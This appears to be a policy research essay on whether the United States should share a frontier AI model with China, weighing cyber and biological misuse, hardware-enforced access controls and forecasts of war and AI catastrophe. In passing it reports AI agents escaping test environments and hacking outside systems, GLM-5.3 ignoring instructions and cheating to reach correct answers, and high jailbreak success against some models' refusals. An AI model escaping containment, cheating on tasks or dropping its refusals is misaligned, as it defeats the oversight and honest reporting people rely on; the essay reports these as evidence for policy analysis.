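Defenders can also make use of the months of delay. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, its first model that could build sophisticated exploits (code that uses a flaw in software to break into it) by itself. Those organisations used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published. About five months after Mythos Preview appeared, anyone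 could download GLM-5.3, which has a similar ability. If the United States had given China Mythos Preview in April and a Chinese company had put it online, attackers would have started working on those flaws at the same time as defenders.

### Copying and falling costs

How soon China would catch up without a transfer depends partly on the United States. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) divide Chinese capability into what China produces with its own chips, engineers and data, and what it derives from America. The second part includes smuggled chips, espionage, research help from American models, and distillation of those models' answers. They ask how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down and China had less new American work to draw on.

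Suppose China can close a seven-month gap in seven months only because half of its progress comes from American sources. If the United States cut off those sources, China would need fourteen months, so sharing a model would add fourteen months of danger instead of the seven it would add if the sources stayed open. A government that expects China to keep using American sources should therefore see less harm in sharing than one that expects to cut them off.

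Experts disagree about how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI progress. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), investigating jointly with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party, concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. It cites federal investigations that found major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the models' answers. A blog essay, *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), accepts that such answers are an efficient way to get a model started on reasoning, but argues that they are far from the main cause of Chinese progress, which would continue without them.

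The computing gap gives the committee's view some support. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. Companies with so much less to spend would not normally stay within a few months of the frontier, so they are either getting help or using their chips much better.

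Hacking offers a partial test. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% and never gained full control of the target, the most serious outcome. The best American models gained full control on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. That is plausible, because a developer copying another model learns only from the answers it can get, and American companies try to stop their public models from writing exploits. But within weeks Z.ai had a model that came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits, so Chinese developers can evidently make fast progress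 even where American models' answers are hard to collect.

Falling costs affect how many people can use a capability more than they affect when China gets it. A government can afford to run a frontier model on the day it gets a copy, but a small criminal group may have to wait for the price to drop. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost about $220 in seven months and $77 in a year. Some Chinese open models are already cheap to run. In UK AISI's tests, on tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 28 cents.

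### What attackers do with open models

In an earlier assessment of the period to 2027, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged it almost certain that most groups below the top rank of attackers, including criminals, would use or adapt commercial and open-source AI. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that by November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but of familiar kinds, and the agency thought ordinary good security would have stopped nearly all of them.

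Over a few days in late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, which relied on public reports, the attacker used an open-source Chinese tool for testing network security, running on a DeepSeek model.

The timing of GLM-5.3's release at the end of August is weak evidence that it caused the rise in attacks. The Korean attacker used a different model, and resold access to closed models contributed to the British cases. Attackers also misuse closed American models directly. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* describes a state-sponsored group that turned Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into an autonomous attack platform. Anthropic could at least see and report this misuse. The law firm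 adds that the most skilled attackers may choose open models to avoid being watched, so reported cases probably understate what they do.

Laboratory tests suggest that the newest open models can do much more than run familiar attacks quickly:

- Kimi K3 completed UK AISI's 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts. The best closed models managed it in six or seven.
- GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.
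- Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, as 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026) reported.

The simulated networks were easier targets than a bank. UK AISI's network has no staff defending it, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately planted route to the goal. A model that reaches the goal once in ten attempts can threaten a small, badly protected company, but that result is little evidence about whether it could successfully attack a power grid.

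For someone concerned mainly with catastrophe, biology matters more than hacking, because a released pathogen can't be recalled the way a hacked computer system can usually be restored. There is much less public evidence about biology. According to Huxiu's translation of a Center for a New American Security report, DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6% on a test of virology skills, compared with a human average of 22.6%. DeepSeek released that model in January 2025, so current open models are probably better. But answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it, and UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking results. Governments have good reason not to publish the most important number for this question, which is how much a current model would help a small group make a biological weapon.

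### Testing and safeguards in the two countries

Chinese developers' safeguards against misuse are clearly weaker than those of the leading American companies. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's refusals between 64% and 100% of the time, and the same techniques never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic, which chose these tests, competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, and has campaigned for tighter controls on China, so its choice deserves some suspicion. But government evaluators have found similar weaknesses in other Chinese models. Kimi K3 attempted all the offensive work that UK AISI and CAISI gave it, despite its safeguards. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused UK AISI's tasks, but complied after the testers asked again a few times. CAISI called GLM-5.2's record on safeguards and security "mixed," and in 2025 it found that DeepSeek's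 earlier models were behind American ones in both security and performance.

These evaluations do not compare the two countries' models on equal terms. In the Kimi K3 tests, CAISI and UK AISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their maximum capabilities. The results show that Kimi K3 would help an attacker, but they do not provide a comparable refusal rate for the American models.

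Z.ai was more careful with GLM-5.3 than Chinese developers had been before. It warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Z.ai described several layers of protection, including systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights. *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes the researcher as saying that Chinese practice is becoming more sophisticated.

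The delay was short and the protections were mostly temporary. Screening and monitoring work only while people use the model on Z.ai's own computers. Once someone downloads the weights, the only protection left is the model's training to refuse, and the House committee estimates that removing such safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the companies' most capable hacking models.

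The American record is less impressive on controlling the models themselves than on controlling users. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked into outside systems. GLM-5.3 has related faults. It repeatedly ignored instructions in Irregular's tests, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in some cases it cheated to get the right answer.

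Anthropic publishes assessments of the risk from its own models, so outsiders can check them for mistakes. The evaluation group METR did this in October 2026, in its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models pursuing the wrong goals was low. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and suspected that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

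If METR is right that limited capability keeps the risk of losing control low today, the leader's own risk will rise with its next few models, and a careful American company may not be much safer in this respect than a Chinese one. The rival would still add to the total risk, as any second holder would. The largest measured difference between the two countries' practices is in refusing harmful requests from users, but that difference matters little if the only user is a government that can remove the refusals.

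### A copy that stays secret and a copy that everyone has

A Chinese government that received an American model could keep it on guarded computers and limit its use to a few ministries. The government might use it to plan cyberattacks or improve weapons, and its engineers might lose control of the model. But the United States could hold the government responsible, threaten to retaliate and talk to it about accidents. China's leaders would also have a strong interest in keeping the model away from terrorists, for their own safety.

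If the weights became public, these restraints would mostly disappear. UK AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse persistent and irreversible. Some people who downloaded the model would have nothing to lose from a catastrophe, and threats of retaliation would not deter them.

An example with invented numbers shows the difference in scale. Suppose a rival government with the leader's model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and that the weaker models it would otherwise use carry no such risk. Suppose also that a thousand groups around the world want to cause one, and that each would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of succeeding each year if it had the weights. Together, the groups add a risk of about 9.5% a year, by the same arithmetic as for several states. The table uses the smallest, average and largest gaps Epoch AI has measured between the two countries, and assumes that the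 public would otherwise get an equally capable open model when China caught up.

| Months until the rival would have caught up | Added risk if the rival keeps the model secret | Added risk if the weights become public at once |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3% | 3.6% |
| 7 | 0.6% | 6.2% |
| 14 | 1.2% | 12% |

With a seven-month gap, even a one-in-ten chance of immediate public release would roughly double the expected danger of sharing, from 0.6% to about 1.1%. A leader deciding whether to share should therefore worry at least as much about the model spreading beyond the rival as about the rival's intentions.

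The chance that each group succeeds is the least certain number in this example. If the model gives no real help with weapons of mass destruction, the chance is close to zero, and a public release adds crime but very little risk of catastrophe. If the model could guide someone with little training through making a pathogen, 1 in 10,000 might be far too low. The figures also leave out the benefits of open models. Companies can use them to find flaws in their own software without sending it to anyone, and defenders who cannot get access to Mythos Preview may depend on them.

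The right-hand column also assumes that Chinese developers will keep publishing models as capable as their best. If they stopped, a leaked American model could give attackers capabilities they would otherwise have to wait years for. A stricter Chinese policy would thus make a leak less likely but more harmful.

### Would China publish a shared model?

China's best-known developers publish their weights as a business strategy, and the government encourages them. The House committee quotes an instruction from the State Council, China's cabinet, to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence." Researchers at a state academy have written about making foreigners dependent on Chinese technology by combining cheap exports with products that are hard to give up. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), GLM-5.2 had skills rivalling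 those of leading American models at about half the running cost. The committee found such models in wide use across the American economy. A company that has built its customer base this way is unlikely to stop because Americans worry about misuse.

China's government would probably not deliberately release a shared American model. Z.ai publishes its own work to win customers, but the government would want the American model for its strategic value, and would lose much of that value by giving it to everyone, including Taiwan and India. Governments do not usually publish their best military technology. Beijing has also considered limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, and some Chinese companies now require large commercial users to negotiate separate licences. The United States could make a release even less likely by giving the model to a ministry under an agreement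 that forbids passing it on.

Distillation is the more likely way for the American model's abilities to reach the public. If the Chinese government let domestic companies use the model, even without giving them the weights, they could train their own models on its answers and publish those models. They would not need the fraudulent accounts that American companies now try to detect, and they could ask for the material that those companies block. The published models would probably be somewhat weaker than the original, but they could put a good part of its abilities online well before the seven months were over, without anyone in China deciding to release the American model itself.

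Theft is the other route, and its likelihood depends on the security of the organisation that holds the copy. Outsiders know little about security at Chinese state laboratories, which may be better than at a start-up. To limit the risk of theft, the United States would prefer the recipient to be a small, well-guarded government project with no commercial partners. But a military project would also be the recipient most likely to use the model against the United States. China would probably want its companies to have access, since the model would otherwise bring it few economic benefits.

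The expected danger therefore depends heavily on the form of the transfer. A model that China was months from matching would add a fairly small risk of catastrophe if a government kept it and guarded it well. The same model could add several times as much risk if it went to companies that build and publish their own systems. The leader has to plan for the second case unless it can control who uses the model and what they can learn from it.

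## Can access be controlled and still reassure?

A shared model is most dangerous when it spreads beyond the government that received it. If the leader could let its rival use a model without letting it copy the weights or remove the safeguards, theft and public release would be much smaller worries, and the case against sharing would be weaker. But the controls that make access safer also tend to make it less reassuring to the rival.

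### Who can switch it off

The table compares the main ways of giving access. Controlled deployment appears twice because the leader can build in an expiring licence or leave it out. The entries for controlled deployment assume that the hardware works as intended.

| Form of access | Can the leader withdraw it? | Can the recipient use it privately? | Can the weights leak? | Can the recipient remove the safeguards? |
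|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored network access | Yes, at once | No | Only from the leader's machines | No |
| Controlled deployment, expiring licence | Yes, when the licence runs out | Yes | Only if someone breaks the hardware | Only by breaking the hardware |
| Controlled deployment, no licence | No | Yes | Only if someone breaks the hardware | Only by breaking the hardware |
| Full weights | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, cheaply |
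| Joint project | Partly: it can leave, but the rival keeps what it has learned | Not on shared machines | Yes, from any of the project's sites | Only if the partners agree or one takes a copy |

Network access is the safest kind to give, because the leader can read the requests, refuse the dangerous ones and close the account. For the same reasons, it reassures the laggard very little. A Chinese ministry that used an American-hosted model to look for weaknesses in its own networks would reveal those weaknesses to the United States, and it would probably lose access to the model in the first days of a crisis over Taiwan. Access that the leader can end at will therefore does little to protect the laggard's odds in a later war. Giving the laggard the full weights would protect those odds more, but the leader would then have no control over the model.

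Encryption could make network access more private. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called an enclave, that hides the user's data from the company operating the machine. But *Double Blind Evals* (2026) points out that this protection fails if the operator and the chip's manufacturer collude. If both were American, Chinese officials would have to assume that they might collude. Encryption also would not stop the leader from disconnecting the service.

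An expiring licence is one possible compromise. A one-year licence would outlast most crises, but both governments would know when it would end. A rival that expected no renewal would have a reason to act before then, as in the earlier example where a single transfer secured only one period of peace.

### Hardware that enforces agreed rules

The most developed proposal for access that is both permanent and controlled comes from Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure together with its memory and a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could encrypt it, sign it, or block operations that broke a set of rules. A leader could use such devices to share a model in four steps:

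1. The leader encrypts the weights so that only particular devices can decrypt them.
2. The rival runs those devices in its own data centre, where nobody outside can read its requests.
3. The devices run the model only with the agreed safeguards in place, and never release the weights.
4. If anyone tries to open an enclosure, it wipes the secret keys inside. It can also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

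Petrie and colleagues describe the result as "irrevocable private black box access." The rival would become a holder of the model but could not retrain it or pass it on. These limits matter because, in the earlier example, a secret copy added a small risk and a public copy added about ten times as much.

The hardware would secure only the model the leader had already handed over. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider a rule under which the leader's chips would block deployment of a new model until the rival had received it. That would be hard to build without a trusted third party acting like an escrow agent. They think states would more likely expect each other to share and enforce this by other means, perhaps with the recipient paying a market price. The rival would then still depend on a promise to get the next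 model.

### The update problem

Even the first model might be less permanent than it seems. A chip's owner controls what signals reach it and can block an order to stop. Petrie and colleagues conclude that the only reliable remote off-switch is a licence that expires unless someone renews it. A leader that wanted to offer permanent access would leave this licence out. But the devices would also need security updates, perhaps every three months, and could be designed to stop working if they missed one. Whoever signed the updates could then cut the rival off by withholding one.

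One remedy is a baseline set of rules that the device falls back on when its other permissions lapse. Governments could sign the shared model so that the baseline always allows it. But nobody could reliably fix a loophole in the baseline later, and a model's full danger may become clear only long after its release.

Another remedy is to divide the power to renew the licence among several governments. Suppose any two of five governments, including China and the United States, could extend it. The United States could then cut China off only if the other three also refused to sign. This would protect China in an ordinary quarrel with Washington while leaving a way to stop the model after an abuse that alarmed everyone. However, both countries would have to agree on the other three governments, and each would worry that those governments could be pressured in a crisis.

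### Devices that neither side trusts the other to build

The leader would fear that the rival could break into the devices, while the rival would fear that the leader had hidden a way to spy on it or shut the devices down. Pakistani officials had the same fear about American locks for nuclear weapons. Aarne and Petrie note long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, so the rival would have some reason for suspicion.

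They suggest three ways to reach a design that both sides accept. Experts from each side could examine an existing design, or they could create a new one together and justify every choice to each other. If they could not cooperate that closely, each side could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock itself whenever the two processors disagreed. One side's enclosure could also sit inside the other's. Duplication might raise the cost of the security measures from about 5% to 10% of the cost of the AI chip.

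Someone could tamper with even a well-designed device in the factory. Aarne and Petrie therefore want cameras and representatives of each bloc at every production site, independent testing of every guarantee processor, and close examination of perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If an attacker slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, that sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one.

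This method suits a treaty that limits large training runs, because breaking one would take many compromised chips. It protects a shared model less well. Aarne and Petrie accept that extracting a model might require only one compromised device, and the same sample would have a 0.1% chance of catching it. Assigning devices to customers at random would make it harder for a saboteur to obtain the compromised one. But the rival would also have thousands of uncompromised devices, and could ruin some while learning how to open one.

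Inspectors could count the devices and look for damage. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying and enforcing agreements on frontier AI. Seven include on-site inspectors, but only four include a kill switch in the hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten think that inspectors, cameras, hardware controls and measurements of power use would together be sufficient for declared sites, with shutting down the whole facility as a last resort. In a Chinese data centre, however, Chinese guards would control the doors and the power supply. Inspections would also give the United States more information about how China was using the model.

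For most treaties, it is enough that cheating can be detected, because a state that expects to be caught may decide not to cheat. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues for this standard, on the model of nuclear inspections, because no chip can be perfectly tamper-proof. But if a leader that had shared its weights discovered a broken enclosure, the weights would probably already be gone, and it could not get them back. Sharing weights therefore requires stronger hardware than verifying a treaty does.

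### The state of the hardware in 2026

Nobody had built a complete system of this kind by the end of 2026. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the most useful ones for treaties between states were the least mature. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, reached a similar view of the hardware for protecting weights. Work on locating chips is the closest to use, and Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examined it in detail in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*.

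| Component | What it would do | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks | Show that a chip is roughly where it should be | Early prototype on Nvidia's H100 chip; Nvidia developing its own version |
| Confidential computing | Hide weights and requests while the chip is working | On sale, but not built to withstand sustained attack by the most capable states |
| Tamper-resistant module for weights | Keep weights from a state that has the device in its hands | Probably several years from production |
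| Guarantee processor with enforceable rules | Run only permitted work | Needs research and development |
| Approval of training runs by several governments | Stop one state from acting alone | No prototype |

According to Gekker and colleagues, OpenAI is working with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon, to use confidential computing when running their models. It could let a company keep a model secret while running it on a customer's machines, which is controlled deployment on a small scale. But a state with its own chip laboratories is a much stronger opponent than a bank that rents a model. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's SGX, an older technology of this kind. Ansari wrote in April 2026 that the version on Nvidia's chips did not yet protect work spread across many chips, though Nvidia had said it would add that protection.

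Gekker and colleagues want a single sealed module that would store the weights and do all the computing, with no operating system to attack. They cite estimates that tamper resistance against the strongest states would take 18 months to four years to develop. Ansari gives the same range for developing hardware that meters and limits what a chip does, plus another four years for it to spread widely. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that older chips would run for years with few or no guarantees, and that the plan depends on Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

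The hardware's slow spread matters less for sharing a model than for a worldwide treaty, because a leader could put the shared model in a single guarded data centre. The time needed to develop the hardware matters more, because China has trailed the American frontier by about seven months. A leader that began this work only when it wanted to share a model would finish long after China had caught up.

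Progress on locating chips has come from the effort to keep them out of China. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because the reply cannot travel faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that a server network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. An industry group has called the tracking rules in a proposed US law, the Chip Security Act, "potentially infeasible." But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays a congressman's account that Nvidia privately said it could comply. On 1 December, IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that the company would make certain cloud providers abroad verify where its chips are.

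These checks show where a chip is but not what it is running. Inspectors can also be deceived. US prosecutors allege that smugglers, including people at the server maker Super Micro, fooled inspectors with dummy servers carrying copied labels and serial numbers, and that one smuggler posed as an assistant from a local law firm.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that would record traffic between a data centre and the outside world for later checking, without relying on chips that both sides must trust. The records might show that a file as large as a model's weights had left over the network, but not that someone had carried it out on a drive. The gateway is still only a schematic design.

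### Joint projects and other ways to keep a balance

Sharing is one of several ways to stop AI from upsetting the balance of power that Aarne and Petrie discuss. The others are:

- **Caps on inputs.** States could limit the computing power or data used to train a model, but better algorithms would still get more out of the same inputs.
- **Caps on data centres.** States could limit their total computing power, which would require only tracking chips.
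- **Caps on capability.** States could stop at an agreed test score, if they had tests that nobody could game.
- **A mutual veto.** Each bloc could disable much of the other's AI hardware, or block new training runs. A lagging state could use this power to bargain for a slowdown or for access.
- **Limits on armed forces.** States could keep their militaries near their current size, though AI might bring advantages in hacking or strategy without any new weapons.
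- **A joint project.** States could move all frontier development into one international programme.

A leader would rather promise something narrower, such as never developing technology that could defeat the rival's nuclear deterrent. Aarne and Petrie expect laggards to resist this, because they would be too weak to negotiate by the time an unforeseen threat appeared. This commitment problem gives a laggard reason to insist on a balance of power early.

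A joint project needs less special hardware during development, since the partners work on the same system and have fewer secrets to keep from each other. They would still have to check that nobody was running a rival project elsewhere and decide where to put the computers. If the computers were all in the United States, an American government could seize them, but spreading them across several countries would give thieves more sites to attack.

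*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a version that would begin without China. The United States and its allies would start with a pilot, increase their investment and bring in the remaining projects. Agreements with adversaries would come in the fifth and last phase. Belfield argues that an allied project could be safer, more legitimate and less prone to misuse than one run by a company or a single state. During the first four phases, however, China would face a coalition gathering its best AI into one programme, which could increase the fear that the last phase is meant to reduce.

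### What a perfect lock would leave open

Even if the devices worked and nobody ever extracted the weights, the recipient could still do harm with whatever the safeguards allowed. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches for flaws in a computer system. The computation is the same whether the chip's owner means to repair the flaws or exploit them, so the chip cannot detect the difference. If the recipient's use were private, the leader could not tell either. A government could use the model to plan a military campaign, or to search for weaknesses in American power grids by presenting the grids as its own.

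The leader could forbid all such work, but then sharing the model would reassure China less. The United States would keep an unrestricted version for its own armed forces and intelligence agencies, while China's version would not help with the tasks China most feared. China would also have to trust its rival's model without being able to examine the weights for hidden flaws. AI research presents the same difficulty. The transfer speeds up the race if the safeguards allow the recipient to use the model to build a better one, but if they forbid it, the leader can keep pulling ahead.

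Gekker and colleagues warn that even a perfect module would not prevent distillation, and they call this an open problem. If the rival's use were private, the leader could not see it collecting answers in bulk, but the device itself could check for suspicious patterns, add noise to the answers or withhold the model's reasoning. These measures would slow copying, but some would also make the model less useful for honest work.

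The leader would also have to decide how many devices to supply. A few hundred would let Chinese officials test the model without coming close to matching American use of it. Supplying enough to narrow the American advantage in computing power would mean sending China the kind of advanced hardware that the United States now tries to keep from it. The model would fall behind the frontier long before most of the devices needed replacing. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which operators replaced about 0.45% a year, and at that rate roughly 98% of the originals would still be in place after five years.

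## Weighing the two effects with explicit numbers

A leader can compare the war it might prevent with the danger it might add by expressing both as probabilities of catastrophe. The comparison needs four numbers:

- *W* is the chance of a catastrophic war with the rival if the leader does not share.
- *r* is the fraction of that chance that sharing would remove.
- *h* is the chance per year that the rival, once it has the capability, causes a catastrophe through misuse or accident.
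- *T* is the lead time, in years, that the leader gives away.

Sharing lowers the probability of a catastrophe by *W* × *r* and raises it by *h* × *T*. Suppose, for illustration, that *W* is 2%, *r* is 25%, *h* is 3% a year and *T* is eight months. Sharing then lowers the probability by 0.5 percentage points and raises it by 2 points, so a catastrophe becomes more likely overall. The table shows how far each number would have to move, with the others fixed, for the two effects to be equal.

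| What changes | Gain (points) | Cost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 2 |
| *h* falls to 0.75% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *W* rises to 8% | 2 | 2 |
| *T* falls to two months | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *r* rises to 100% | 2 | 2 |

With these numbers, even a transfer that removed all danger of war would only offset the risk it added. The result therefore depends mostly on how *W* compares with *h*, and published forecasts give some idea of both.

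### Forecasts of war

The available surveys cover war in general, not a war over AI. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports how likely 110 experts and 41 superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) thought it was that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median estimate was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. The experts spread the risk roughly evenly over five pairs of rivals, so the United States and China would account for about 1% over twenty years. Very few participants came from East Asia, which is a serious gap because *W* depends on how frightened Chinese leaders are.

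Forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, gave a higher figure for war of any kind. The forecast for *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* (2021) stood at 15% in November 2025. On a related question, forecasters gave a 1.5% chance of nuclear conflict between any of the United States, China and Taiwan by 2035. These figures are rough, since the site also showed 15% for a US-China war before 2050, which would leave no risk in the fifteen years after 2035.

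Strategists can be much gloomier. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 40% of 447 respondents expected a world war within ten years. That share of respondents can't be read as a 40% chance of war.

An illustrative *W* of 2% is therefore high for a catastrophic war between the United States and China over the next decade. Much of the risk has little to do with AI. The median expert in the survey by Williams and colleagues saw a 25% chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of nuclear catastrophe. If fear of the leader's AI accounts for only a fifth of *W*, *r* cannot exceed 20%, however reassuring the transfer is. But forecasts made in 2024 and 2025 may be too low if one side's AI starts visibly improving itself.

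The same survey provides estimates to compare with *r*. The median expert thought that a secure crisis-communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 25%, and that six policies together would halve it. Superforecasters expected reductions of 15% and 42%. Summits between adversaries made no difference to the median forecast. Setting *r* at 25% assumes that sharing frontier AI would reduce risk as much as the network, which was one of the experts' two favourite measures and would give the rival no new capability. If the network already existed and worked as well as the experts expected, *W* would fall from 2% to 1.5%, which would reduce the gain from sharing.

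### Forecasts of catastrophe from AI

Estimates of *h* are harder to find and vary much more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to determine the odds of AI killing all of humanity, and that the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts them at 99% or higher.

Most surveyed experts are far less pessimistic. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 on the chance that an AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of the world's people by 2030. The median expert put that chance at 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Rapid progress means that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

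Estimates are higher when less severe outcomes count as catastrophes. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. But they counted $100 billion in damage or a collapse of democratic norms as catastrophic, and neither is on the scale of a nuclear war.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts about the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median forecast was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 model had already reached that level in 2025.

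A laboratory trial then gave some reason for lower estimates. The non-profit Active Site asked 153 novices to carry out three tasks involved in rebuilding a virus. Of those with AI models and the internet, 5.2% completed all three, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone, a difference that could easily be chance. Forecasters had expected 27% with AI and 12% without, Parry, Williams and colleagues found in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the probability of a large outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. However, the trial used models from mid-2025, and the forecasters expected later ones to help more.

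The next table converts these forecasts into rough yearly chances, assuming that each risk is spread evenly over its period.

| Source | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, experts | Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people | 0.25% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | Same | 0.05% |
| Metaculus | Any war between the United States and China | 1.8% |
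| Metaculus | Nuclear conflict between any of the United States, China and Taiwan | 0.17% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, slow AI progress | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people | 0.02% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, rapid AI progress | Same | 0.25% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, expert-level AI in virology | Epidemic of human origin kills over 100,000 people | 1.5% |
| MIT | Any given one of the 18 most likely AI risks turns catastrophic, on a low bar | At least 2% |

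Forecasts of the same event also vary widely. Nuclear experts and superforecasters differ by a factor of five. Parry and colleagues surveyed forecasters who had not yet seen the trial's results, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range.

People even disagree about which danger is larger. In a 2022 forecasting tournament that the researcher Rose Hadshar helped write up, experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12%, compared with 8% for a nuclear war that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Superforecasters thought such a war was about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe, at 4% compared with about 2%.

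None of these forecasts measures *h* directly, because they cover AI worldwide or anyone with access to a model, whereas *h* concerns one government that gets a particular model early. Still, the illustrative 3% is about twelve times the yearly risk that the median expert estimated for the entire world under rapid progress. Someone who trusts that forecast should use a much smaller *h*.

### How long the reassurance lasts

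With the forecasts entered, the formula seems at first to favour sharing. If *W*, the chance of nuclear conflict by 2035, is 1.5% and *r* is 25%, the gain is about 0.38 percentage points. If *h* is 0.25%, giving away eight months of lead adds only 0.17 percentage points of catastrophic risk.

But that comparison assumes that one transfer reassures China until 2035, even though the leader keeps advancing. If the reassurance instead lasts only as long as the lead time given away, both effects last for *T*. The length of the lead then cancels out, and sharing is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of war times *r* is greater than *h*. On the same forecasts, sharing would remove about 0.04 points of war risk a year and add 0.25 points of AI risk, about six times as much. Repeating the transfer with each new model would prolong both the reassurance and the added AI risk.

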